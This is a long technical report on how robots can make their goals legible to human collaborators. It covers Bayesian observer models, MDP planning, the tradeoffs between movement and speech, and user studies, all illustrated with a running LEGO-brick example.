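# Legible robot policies when a person may expect the wrong goal

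## What it means for a robot to make its goal clear

In robotics, behaviour is legible if someone watching the robot can work out what it is trying to achieve. The term comes from handwriting. Roboticists first applied it to a single arm reaching for an object, and later to longer jobs in which a robot picks one action after another while a person works beside it.

Making the goal clear matters most when a robot and a person share a job but not the instructions for it. Suppose a robot arm and a person take turns placing coloured bricks on a flat plate, and the finished plate should show one of three patterns, A, B or C. Patterns A and B share a row of red bricks but differ in one corner, where A has a blue brick and B has a yellow one. Pattern C has half of the red row and some green bricks of its own. Today's job is A. The robot has this instruction but cannot speak or display text, and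 the person, who built B all last week, assumes today's job is also B. Pattern A is the true goal, and B is the person's goal expectation. Because the two differ, the person has a misconception.

In 2017, Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr developed a method for tasks of this kind in *Legible Action Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* and tested it with people and LEGO bricks. They were motivated by manufacturing, where it is often uneconomic to customise an assembly robot for tasks that differ only slightly, so a person does the part that varies. Equipping the robot to communicate can also be uneconomic, which leaves its choice of the next brick as its only way to inform the person. If it places the nearest red brick, the work advances but the person learns nothing about whether the goal is A or B. Reaching across the bench for the blue corner brick takes longer, but it gives the person a chance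 to notice the mistake before laying a yellow one.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

A robot that moves as people expect may not make its goal clear, though much early work in robotics assumed it would. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that legibility and predictability are distinct and can conflict. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the definitions that most later work uses. Legible motion "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal", while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

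The definitions rest on two inferences that people make all the time. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, the psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) call them "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action". In their example, someone who sees a friend loading a coffee machine infers that she is making coffee. Someone who already knows that she wants coffee expects her to fetch water, heat it, and put coffee in some container. Legible behaviour makes it easy to infer the goal from the action, and predictable behaviour matches the actions people expect when they know the goal.

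In the language of probability, legibility concerns P(goal | actions), the probability that the observer gives to the true goal after seeing the actions so far. Predictability concerns P(actions | goal), the probability the observer would have given to those actions on being told the goal. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

Here P(goal) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the actions. P(actions) is the same for every goal, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer's opinion therefore depends on how well the actions fit one goal relative to the others. An action can be exactly what people expect under the true goal and still not help them identify it, because they would also expect that action under a rival goal.

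Reaching for one of two objects that stand close together shows this well. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that an observer thinks a path exponentially less probable the more it costs. From this they derive an approximate formula for the probability of each goal partway through a reach:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(D − S − R) × P(goal)

D is the cost of going directly from the start to the goal, S is the cost of the path so far, and R is the least cost of reaching the goal from the hand's current position. S + R is therefore the total cost of reaching the goal by the route the hand has taken. The more this total exceeds D, the more probability the goal loses.

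In an invented example, cost is path length, and two objects sit 10 units ahead of the hand, one 1 unit to the right of centre and the other 1 unit to the left. The observer starts with even odds, and the hand is reaching for the object on the right. If it goes straight there, then at the halfway point it is 5.02 units from its target and 5.22 units from the other object, and the formula gives the target a probability of 0.55. This is barely better than chance, even though the straight path is the most predictable one. If the hand instead swings out to a point 3 units right of centre at the same depth, the distances become 5.39 and 6.40, and the probability of the target rises to 0.73. This path is about 12 per cent longer.

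In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, the swing appeared without being programmed, when a computer adjusted a path step by step to make it more legible. Animators have long used the same device, which they call exaggeration. Whether legibility conflicts with predictability depends on the scene. With a single object on the table, the direct reach is both predictable and legible, and with three objects in a row, the clearest way to reach for the middle one is also to go straight at it. The conflict arises in ambiguous scenes, where a collaborator most needs to know the goal. Dragan (2015) concludes in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that planning for predictable motion won't necessarily make the robot's intent clear.

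A robot can make its goal clear and still be unpredictable. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, use the same pair of probabilities and point out that a robot whose target is obvious can still startle people by jittering or abruptly changing its plan.

The vocabulary is less settled in research on task planning. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use "explicable" for behaviour that matches the observer's expectations, which is close to what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by "predictable". They reserve "predictable" for behaviour that leaves few possible ways to finish the plan, once the observer knows the goal and has seen the first steps. A strange route can therefore be predictable in their sense if only one continuation remains. From here on, this report uses "predictable" in Dragan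 and Srinivasa's sense.

### Why people read actions as efficient

The formula for reaching works only if the observer expects the hand to take an efficient route. Observers need some such assumption because the evidence alone leaves too many answers open. Csibra and Gergely describe inferring a goal from an action, and an action from a goal, as inverse problems of this kind. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water. In the other direction, a person who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. The visual system has a similar difficulty in recovering solid shapes from a flat image on the retina, and it copes partly by assuming that light comes from above.

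Csibra and Gergely propose that people interpret actions by assuming they are efficient, which they call the principle of rational action. The observer takes the goal to be the end state that the behaviour would bring about efficiently, given the obstacles and the means available. Habit and imagining oneself in the other's place also play a part in their account, but assuming efficiency lets the observer interpret actions they have never seen before and actors whose bodies are unlike their own. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned the idea into a computational model, in which an observer applies Bayes' rule to the plans that an approximately rational agent would make.

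The tendency appears early in life. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment showing that, by nine months, infants interpret an animated ball jumping a barrier as trying to reach the ball on the other side. Csibra and Gergely list studies in which infants judged people, puppets, robots and geometric shapes by the same standard.

In adults, the expectation affects what they report seeing. Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, showed 85 people films of a hand that vanished partway through a reach, and asked them to touch the spot where they had last seen it. Their responses were shifted towards the efficient path. When the hand arched over empty space, people placed it about 9 pixels lower than when it made the same movement over an obstacle. When it went straight towards an obstacle, they placed it about 6 pixels higher than when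 the way was clear.

Movement that is inefficient for a goal is evidence against that goal, and a robot can use this to make its goal clear. Schachner and Carey (2013) note this rule in introducing their work on dance and ritual, where it is hard to apply because the movements serve no outside end. On the brick bench, fetching the blue brick is a slightly wasteful way to build A at this stage, but it makes no sense as a way to build B, so it signals that the robot is building A.

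The assumption that a robot moves efficiently can also mislead observers, because someone who lacks a relevant fact about the situation will misjudge which motion is efficient, and much about a robot's body is unfamiliar to people. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a two-armed robot to reach for a bottle, each gave a different answer. One of them thought the hand was too big and would knock over the object next to the bottle. A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. If the motion becomes strange enough, people may stop comparing the candidate goals and conclude that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely.

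### Policies, rewards and what the robot cannot see

Building a pattern, unlike reaching for a bottle, takes many separate moves, some of them made by the person. To plan over all of them, a robot needs a mathematical description of the task, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state in an MDP describes the situation at one moment, which here means where each brick lies on the bench. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as placing a red brick or removing a wrong one. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. For the brick task, it could be a gain for every brick that brings the plate closer to A, minus the effort of fetching it.

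A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the reward measures progress and effort, the result is an efficient policy, which pursues the true goal with the least effort regardless of what the person thinks. Rewarding the robot for making the true goal seem more probable to the person produces a legible policy. Zhu and colleagues treat the person as part of the robot's environment, so each step of their MDP includes the robot's move and the person's reply.

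An ordinary MDP assumes that the robot can see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so the robot keeps a probability for each thing the hidden part could be and updates these as evidence arrives. On the bench, the robot can see every brick but has to infer the pattern the person has in mind from the bricks they lay. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a hidden-goal MDP, a POMDP in which a goal is the only hidden variable.

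### The goal, the person's belief and the robot's belief

The true goal is A throughout. It is hidden from the person, but the robot always knows it.

The person assigns each pattern a probability, perhaps 0.80 for B, 0.15 for A and 0.05 for C. These probabilities change as the person watches the robot, and a legible action is one that raises the probability of A.

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the goals the person might be expecting, and it changes as the robot watches the person. Before the robot has seen the person move, it gives patterns A, B and C a probability of one third each, even though the person may already be certain of B. These equal probabilities reflect how little the robot has learned about the person and don't imply any doubt about which pattern is its job.

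Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, write the nested belief as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is the observer. The inner part is the person's belief, which the robot can only estimate. Zhu and colleagues simplify this part by modeling the person as expecting one goal at a time, even though they asked participants to report graded beliefs on a sliding scale. This keeps the hidden variable small, but the model has no separate state for a person who considers goals A and B equally likely.

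The person and the robot can disagree about more than the goal. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show. It therefore uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route shows its goal, and its own map to judge the route's cost. The clearest route crosses some obstacles to stay away from the other rooms the robot might be heading for. On the brick bench, the person and the robot see the same plate, so they can disagree only about the goal.

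Here, "the human's goal" means the goal that the person expects the task to have. In work on assistive robots, the phrase usually means what the human wants, which the robot must find out and help achieve. The person building B has no preference for yellow corners and would switch to A immediately if they learned that A was the job. So when the robot acts against the human's goal, it is correcting the person's mistaken belief about the task.

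### Acting legibly only when the person seems to be wrong

Acting legibly takes extra effort, which is wasted on people who already understand the robot's goal. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the robot act efficiently by default and legibly only while the person seems to expect the wrong goal. The robot estimates from the person's moves which goal they expect. If they seem to expect a wrong one, it follows a policy, learned beforehand, for correcting the most likely misconception. It returns to the efficient policy once the true goal has become probable enough. Targeting one misconception at a time also spares the robot from having to rule out every alternative at once, which can be hard when several patterns are similar.

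"Seems to be wrong" also covers cases where the robot is unsure what the person expects. At the start, it gives each pattern a probability of one third, so it has no good reason to think that the person expects A. Unless the required probability is very low, the robot will act legibly at first and switch to efficient actions only after the person has given some sign of having understood. This can take a while, because A and B both need the red row, and as long as the person lays red bricks, their moves are equally consistent with expecting A or B.

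## Choosing what to convey and by what means

Before a robot acts legibly, its designer has to determine which fact the person is missing and whether movement is a good way to convey it. On the brick bench, the missing fact is the colour of one corner. Someone who does expect A, but who keeps reaching for the same red brick as the robot, needs to know which brick the robot will take next. The "goal" in P(goal | actions) can stand for either fact, so the designer cannot use the formula to choose between them.

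### Where the robot is going, or how it will pass

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared two facts that a robot could signal in a hallway: where it is going and on which side it will pass. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory. Forty-five people walked up and down it, putting a coloured sticker on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the opposite way. Each person did this with five controllers, the programs that choose the robot's movements from moment to moment. All five balanced progress against the risk of collision but differed in what the robot's movement conveyed.

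One controller signalled the destination by treating the two ends of the hallway as candidate goals and rewarding movement that made the correct end more probable, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's arm did with objects on a table. Another signalled a passing side, left or right, which the experimenters had assigned at random. A third chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and revised the choice as they walked. The fourth, Social Momentum, was an older method that treats the robot and the person as two bodies turning about each other. The direction of turning shows which side they will pass on, and the controller rewards movement that strengthens the emerging side. The last controller had no legibility term.

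To compare them, Goyal and colleagues calculated at each moment how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. They counted a conflict as resolved once this predicted distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there, and recorded how long before their closest approach this happened. Participants also rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the movement signalled | Time from resolution to closest approach | Competence |
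|---|---|---|
| Emerging passing side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Passing side, assigned at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Nothing (no legibility) | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

The robot that signalled its destination resolved conflicts no earlier than the one that signalled nothing. People also changed speed more abruptly beside it than beside any of the three that signalled a side, and some complained that it "took the same path I was moving". Signalling a side was enough to resolve conflicts earlier, but only the two controllers that responded to the walker were rated more competent than the one with no legibility.

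Signalling the destination did not help because nobody was in doubt about it. A robot that sets off from one end of a hallway is going to the other end. By Bayes' rule, the straight path has almost no probability under the rival goal, so the most efficient path is already as legible as a path can be. The extra reward could not give the walker any new information, but it did favour the straight line, which the walker was also using. Goyal and colleagues estimated that the robot did 9 per cent of the work of avoiding a collision when it signalled its destination, 14 per cent with no legibility and 23 per cent under Social Momentum.

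Those shares also show a weakness in the timing measure. A robot that steps aside early widens the predicted gap even if the walker has understood nothing. Goyal and colleagues added the measure after the experiment, because answers to their direct question about clarity had shown no significant difference between the five controllers. The question was whether people were "quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". This wording may explain the result, since everyone could tell where the robot was going, but the study still has no direct evidence that people recognized the passing side sooner.

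The results suggest that the better controllers did not merely follow the local custom about which side to walk on. Across all encounters, 69 per cent ended on the same side. The controller with the randomly assigned side matched the custom only 51 per cent of the time, but it still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the controller with no legibility.

### When the person is busy with something else

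All of this assumes the person is watching. In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people walk the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They tested Social Momentum, the adaptive passing side and no legibility. Ratings did not differ between the three, but people walked more smoothly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot with no legibility. The adaptive controller showed a similar improvement that was not statistically significant. Conflicts resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest approach under Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds under the adaptive controller and 0.81 seconds with no legibility.

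Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the benefit was about the same in both groups. The robot's top speed was 0.33 metres per second, well below walking pace, so it was probably safe to pay the robot little attention.

Movement worked much less well in a restaurant task. Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025), in *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers*, had 24 people play a typing game on their phones while a robot waiter brought them two cups, one of which was theirs. When the robot bowed slightly and turned to bring the right cup closer, 45.8 per cent took the right one, about the rate expected from guessing. When it also spoke and showed the answer on its screen, 95.8 per cent did. Many people missed the movement, and those who saw it did not always assume the nearer cup was theirs. Getting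 their attention was a separate problem, as 19 of the 24 had failed to notice the robot when it arrived silently in an earlier part of the study.

The two results are compatible if movement helps in two different ways. When the robot in the hallway moves to one side, a distracted walker can take the other side without working out what the robot intends. The turned tray helps the customer only if they notice and interpret it. A blue brick on the plate falls between these cases. The person will probably see it, because it stays where the robot put it and they are likely to look at the plate before adding their own brick. But they still have to infer that today's job is A, and they could instead conclude that the robot has made a mistake.

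### Movement compared with lights, speech and text

Speech and text usually convey a robot's intention better than posture and gesture do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, in everyday situations such as meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. Each person watched ten clips and chose the robot's next action from six options. With no signal, about 14 per cent of answers were right, roughly what guessing would give. Body movements such as leaning, crouching or extending the arm raised this to 44 per cent. The figure was 58 per cent with lights, 82 with speech and 88 with text.

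Body movement made people more accurate but no more confident. Average confidence was about 4.2 out of 7 with body movement, 4.7 with no signal, and more than 5.5 with speech or text. Differences in trust were not significant.

These percentages overstate how well text and speech work, because a display reading "TURNING LEFT" practically gives the answer to a question in which "Turn Left" is an option. They may also understate how well movement works, because Cohen and colleagues kept the robot's path the same within each situation and varied only its posture and gestures, which they had not optimised for clarity. A lean to the left is a sign that people have to decode, whereas a curved reach or a well-chosen brick conveys information by making the rival goals look inefficient. The study therefore shows that people understood words better than gestures, but leaves open how much better they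 would understand words than a legible choice of action.

The online setting is a further reason for caution. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran the same comparison online and at a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot conveyed messages either through the speech, gaze and gestures of a small humanoid mounted on it or, with the humanoid removed, through only the strip of lights on its base. They analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and recruited 139 museum visitors, who watched the real robot in groups. The average share of correct interpretations was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights.

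How well people understood the lights depended on the message. Over both settings, 33 per cent understood that a sweeping yellow light announced a turn, while 77 per cent understood the humanoid when it looked left, pointed and said it would turn. For an internal error, 77 per cent understood a pulsing red light and 91 per cent understood the humanoid. This gap was smaller, presumably because people already associate red lights with faults.

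The plain light did better in one case. When an obstacle blocked the robot, 77 per cent read the red light as an error, compared with 54 per cent for the humanoid with speech and 28 per cent for the humanoid without it. The spoken message asked people to clear the way, so someone who took it as a request for attention was nearly right. The drop from 54 to 28 per cent suggests that people relied heavily on the words and that the gestures were ambiguous without them.

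Gaze and gesture are more useful for showing a place. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025), 28 people guessed where on a touchscreen a humanoid was about to point after its arm stopped 60 or 80 per cent of the way there. They guessed more accurately when the robot both looked and pointed than when it did only one, and they answered fastest when it only looked. Guesses based on gaze alone were more accurate than those based on an arm stopped at 60 per cent, but less accurate than those based on an arm stopped at 80. A robot that turns its head towards the blue brick could therefore show the person which brick comes next before its arm movement makes that clear.

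Adding a second channel doesn't always help. Cohen and colleagues found that combining an explicit signal (speech, text or lights) with another signal that agreed with it did not improve accuracy, although confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed. They also made clips with contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body twisted left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, and confidence dropped more when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Even so, confidence did not fall below its level with no signal, and trust fell only slightly.

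Someone who receives contradictory signals and remains fairly confident may act on the wrong one. A robot that announces pattern A and then removes a correct blue brick from the plate would put the person in this position, so a robot that can speak still has to choose actions that fit its words.

### Planning words and actions together

A robot can keep its words and actions consistent by planning them as a single decision. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) does this for a robot whose path crosses a pedestrian's. The robot can signal through a device the pedestrian wears that it will yield or go first. For each possible message, including none, the planner finds the best movement to go with it, and the robot carries out the best pair. The planner applies a fixed penalty to every message because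 frequent messages distract and annoy people.

Che and colleagues also assume that the effect of a message fades, since a robot crossing someone's path may change its mind. With two possible intentions and no other evidence, the probability that the pedestrian gives to the one announced is

P(intention | message) = (K + 1) / (K + 2)

where K is the remaining strength of the message and shrinks exponentially with time. If K starts at 8, the probability is 0.9 at first. It is down to 0.75 when K reaches 2, and it approaches 0.5, an even chance, as the message loses its force. In a user study, people found the resulting behaviour easier to understand than plain collision avoidance, made less effort and trusted the robot more. On the brick bench, a message about the pattern would stay true all day, so it would lose force only if the person forgot it.

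Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, give a more general model, in which the robot chooses both an action and a message at every step and the message can be silence. The reward is a weighted average of two parts, one for progress on the task, less the cost of messages, and one for how close the observer's belief is to the truth. The observer updates that belief on both kinds of evidence:

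new belief in a goal ∝ P(action | goal) × P(message | goal) × old belief in that goal

The first factor depends on the rationality parameter, a number that sets how strictly the observer expects actions to serve the goal. The second factor allows for unreliable messages. In Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, the observer expects a correct message with probability 0.4, a wrong one with probability 0.1, and no message otherwise.

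Suppose the bench robot did have a lamp, which could glow blue for A, yellow for B or green for C. The person starts with probabilities of 0.80 for B, 0.15 for A and 0.05 for C. They expect a blue light with probability 0.4 if the goal is A, and 0.05 if it is B or C, because the total probability of 0.1 for a wrong colour is split between two colours. One blue flash therefore raises the probability of A from 0.15 to 0.59, and a second raises it to 0.92. The second figure is probably too high, because it treats the two flashes as independent evidence, and a lamp that was wrong once could easily be wrong again for the same reason.

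Miura and Zilberstein illustrate the division of labour between movement and messages with a maze that has five possible goals, A to E, each with a colour and a shape. The robot is heading for C, a green square. Its first diagonal steps count against B and D but fit A, C and E equally well. The message "green" then counts against E, and "square" counts against A, which leaves C. Waiting to send "green" makes sense mainly because the robot's next few steps may make a message unnecessary. Miura and Zilberstein instead say the robot waits because "green" would at first leave A, C and D all probable, but the observer's final belief is the same whatever order the evidence arrives in.

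Messages are most useful when actions are unreliable evidence of the robot's goal. In another of their examples, a robot arm sorts rubbish and sometimes drops an item into the wrong bin. An observer who sees a water bottle land in the trash doesn't know whether the arm slipped or the robot misunderstands recycling. If the robot names the intended bin beforehand, the observer can tell which happened.

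Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best plan this way is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They therefore use a search that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. With nine moves and five messages in the maze, each step offers 45 combinations. They improve the search by having it pick the message and the move one after the other, so it can largely drop a misleading message without trying it with every move. This helped most in the rubbish-sorting task and rarely did harm.

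The model assumes an observer who only watches, but the person at the bench also lays bricks. Miura and Zilberstein did not test whether real observers update their beliefs as the model assumes.

The same reasoning applies to choosing what a robot says. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats this as selecting the part of a plan from which people can infer the goal. On the bench, "the corner is blue" would let a person identify the goal, while "I am adding a red brick" would be true but unhelpful.

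### When to speak, when to act legibly and when to do neither

These studies suggest the following order of decisions, although none of them tested it as a whole.

1. Identify the fact that would change what the person does. If they already know it, or would do the same without it, the robot should work efficiently and stay silent.
2. Check whether the efficient action already makes that fact clear, as the straight path does for a destination in a hallway. If so, the robot should take that action and add nothing.
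3. If the fact is still in doubt and fits into a short phrase, the robot should say it or display it, provided that it has the means and the person is likely to notice and understand. A busy person may need a sound first. The robot's next actions should agree with the message.
4. If the robot has no such channel, as on the brick bench, or noise or language makes it unreliable, the robot should act legibly. It should also do so when the movement helps the person directly, for example by leaving them room to pass. The clearest possible movement may be too much, since some participants in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) found it overly assertive.

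## Modelling how a person reads the robot's actions

To choose a brick that corrects the person's mistake, the robot on the bench has to predict what they will conclude from each choice. It does this with an observer model, which takes an action and gives the probability the person would then assign to each goal. The robot can run this model for every available brick before picking one up.

### From rewards to beliefs

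To build the model, a designer first lists the goals the person might have in mind, which on the bench are patterns A, B and C. Each goal needs a prior, the probability that the person gives it before the robot moves. The prior can come from habit, as it does for someone who built B all last week, or depend on how easy each goal is. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, gives nearby goals a higher prior. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) reports that a model with a prior of this kind made inferences close to people's.

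The model also needs a likelihood, the probability that the robot would choose a given action if it were pursuing a given goal. Zhu and colleagues derive it from the assumption that people expect efficiency:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action under that goal)

Here β is the rationality parameter, and the reward combines progress towards the pattern with the effort, difficulty or danger of the move. For each goal, the designer divides each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, so that the likelihoods add up to one. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one.

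Suppose the robot can choose between three bricks. Brick s is a red one close to the arm, from the half of the red row that all three patterns share. Brick u is a red one from the other half of the row, so it fits A and B but not C. Brick v is the blue corner brick, which fits A and C because both have that blue corner. The robot earns 2 points for a brick that fits the pattern and nothing for one that doesn't. It loses 1 point for choosing u or v, because the arm has to reach across the bench. With β = 1, the likelihoods are as follows.

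| Brick | Rewards under A, B, C | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Likelihood under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (near, red) | 2, 2, 2 | 0.576 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| u (far, red) | 1, 1, −1 | 0.212 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| v (far, blue) | 1, −1, 1 | 0.212 | 0.035 | 0.259 |

A person might give A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1. If the robot places the blue brick, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.042 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.026 for C. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises A to 0.46 and C to 0.28, and lowers B to 0.26. If the robot instead places the near red brick, which is the most efficient move, A falls to 0.17 and B rises to 0.73, slightly strengthening the person's misconception.

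The near brick fits every pattern, but it still counts against A because A gives the robot more good alternatives. A robot building A could sensibly place any of the three bricks, whereas one building B or C has only two sensible choices and will place the near brick more often. For the same reason, the blue brick is slightly better evidence for C than for A, and A remains more likely than C only because its prior was higher.

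Some evidence suggests that people are sensitive to the alternatives a robot passes up. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, showed people two nearly identical maps on which an office robot took a roundabout route. One map had more good alternative routes. The 22 people who passed a check question rated the robot's route 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on that map and 7.6 on the other. The difference is small but in the direction the likelihood formula predicts.

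### How efficient the person expects the robot to be

The rationality parameter β determines how much one brick can change the person's belief about the goal. If β is 0, the person treats the robot's choices as random, and the probability they assign to A stays at 0.20 after the blue brick. That probability rises to 0.32 when β is 0.5 and to 0.61 when β is 2. When β is 0.5, the person still considers B the most probable goal after the blue brick, with a probability of 0.49. A designer who sets β too high will therefore expect one brick to convince the person when they are still unsure.

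A low β can also represent a person who cannot easily tell apart plans of similar cost, not just one who considers the robot careless. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues point this out in a later version of their work, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. On the bench, someone who doesn't notice that the blue brick is further away would have a low β for this reason.

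A single number cannot represent every kind of imperfect behaviour. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* acknowledges that the exponential formula allows for occasional slips but not for systematic limits on planning. For instance, an agent that looks only a few moves ahead will repeatedly walk into the same kind of dead end. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that alternates between planning a little and acting. Their method inferred goals accurately even when the agent failed or had to backtrack, and it did better than methods that treat every departure from the best plan as noise. An observer model of this kind would suit a robot that sometimes takes a wrong turn and corrects itself.

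Zhu and colleagues instead used a simpler model of the observer, which assumes that the person judges each brick by its immediate reward, without working out how the rest of the assembly would go. They considered it highly unlikely that a person could do the full calculation. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) similarly argues that exact inference would require the observer to consider every plan for every goal, which is almost impossible in a complex situation. However, the simpler model undervalues preparatory moves, because they have little immediate reward. If the robot pushes a brick aside to make room for the next one, the model will treat the move as nearly pointless whichever pattern the robot is building, though most people would probably see its purpose.

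Another option is to base the likelihoods on human behaviour. *Legible Shared Autonomy* evaluates a robot's action by how probable it would be if a user were pursuing each goal. This makes sense if people interpret a robot as they would another person, but less sense when the robot's body makes different movements easy. For example, a robot with a long arm may easily reach a brick at the far end of the bench that a person would find awkward to reach.

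### Remembering every brick or only the latest

When the robot places a second brick, the designer has to decide what to assume the person remembers of the first. An observer who remembers the whole history uses the belief left by each action as the prior for the next. If the robot places the blue brick and then the near red one, with the likelihoods unchanged, this observer's belief in A rises from 0.20 to 0.46 and then falls to 0.41, so the red brick only partly offsets the blue one.

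In the 2017 model, the person uses only the latest action and tends to keep whatever goal they already expect. Zhu and colleagues represent this tendency with an inertia coefficient, c. If there are n goals, the probability that the person expects a particular goal next is

P(next goal | state, current goal, action) ∝ c × P(next goal | state, action) if the next goal is the current one

P(next goal | state, current goal, action) ∝ (1 − c)/(n − 1) × P(next goal | state, action) otherwise

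Bayes' rule gives P(next goal | state, action) as the likelihood of the action multiplied by the probability of the goal given the state of the plate. The coefficient lies between 1/n and 1. At 1/n every goal has the same weight, so the person has no tendency to stick to the old one, while at 1 they never change their mind.

Zhu and colleagues don't give a rule for the probability of a goal given the plate. If that probability is the same for all three patterns, the coefficient acts as a prior. For a person who expects B, a coefficient of 0.7 is equivalent to a prior of 0.7 for B and 0.15 each for A and C. Placing the blue brick then gives probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.41 for C. The earlier calculation gave 0.46 for A because that person already thought A twice as likely as C. A model with one expected goal at a time cannot represent that preference. If the coefficient is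 above about 0.79, B remains the most probable goal after the blue brick is placed.

The two observers differ more after the second brick. If the person still expects B when the robot places the near red brick, the 2017 model gives A a probability of only 0.13, the same as if the robot had never placed the blue brick. If the blue brick had persuaded the person to expect A, inertia would favour A, which would have a probability of 0.66. A designer could make the model take earlier bricks into account by giving a higher probability to patterns that match the plate, because the person can still see the blue brick.

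Using only the latest action suits a robot that plans with an MDP, because it needs a reward it can calculate from the current state and action alone. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) uses the same simplification for MDP planning and contrasts it with Dragan's method, which evaluates the whole path so far.

People seem to remember more than the latest move when they infer a goal, but leaving out the earlier moves usually makes little difference to a model's predictions. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. The animations paused at various points so that viewers could rate how likely each goal was. An observer model that used the whole path and assumed a fixed goal correlated with their ratings at 0.82. A model that used only the latest move reached 0.96. The best model, at 0.97, used the whole path but allowed the dot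 to change its goal on the way.

For most of the animations, the latest-move model and the best model made similar predictions, because the latest move and the earlier path pointed to the same goal. The exceptions were mazes in which the dot could either go around a wall or pass through a gap in it. If it went around, it was probably not heading for the goal that the gap would have brought closer. When the next few moves fitted two goals equally well, viewers still used this clue and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the latest-move model rated them about equally. But when the dot then took a clear step towards the less likely goal, viewers changed their minds at once, which the fixed-goal model failed to predict.

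This suggests that a person at the bench will remember the blue brick as long as later bricks are ambiguous. The dot in the mazes also left a visible trail to help viewers remember its path, much as bricks stay on the plate. One important difference is that viewers of the mazes could explain a change of direction by supposing that the dot had changed its goal. The job at the bench stays the same all day, so a person who goes from expecting B to expecting A has to accept that they were wrong.

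### Evidence that people hold on to what they believe

The inertia coefficient represents a reluctance to change one's mind that goes beyond the ordinary effect of a prior. Zhu and colleagues cite *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), which tested whether beliefs survive when the evidence for them turns out to be false. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, in cases suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some students then learned that the experimenters had made up the cases. Afterwards, all the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make risky choices.

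In the second experiment, with 60 students, the estimates of those who still believed the cases differed by about 111 points between the two versions, on a scale of 200. This gap should have disappeared among students who knew the cases were fictitious, but it was still about 54 points. It was 74 points among those who had written an explanation of the pattern before learning the truth. The extra effect of explaining was not statistically significant on this measure alone, but it was when Anderson and colleagues combined all three of their measures.

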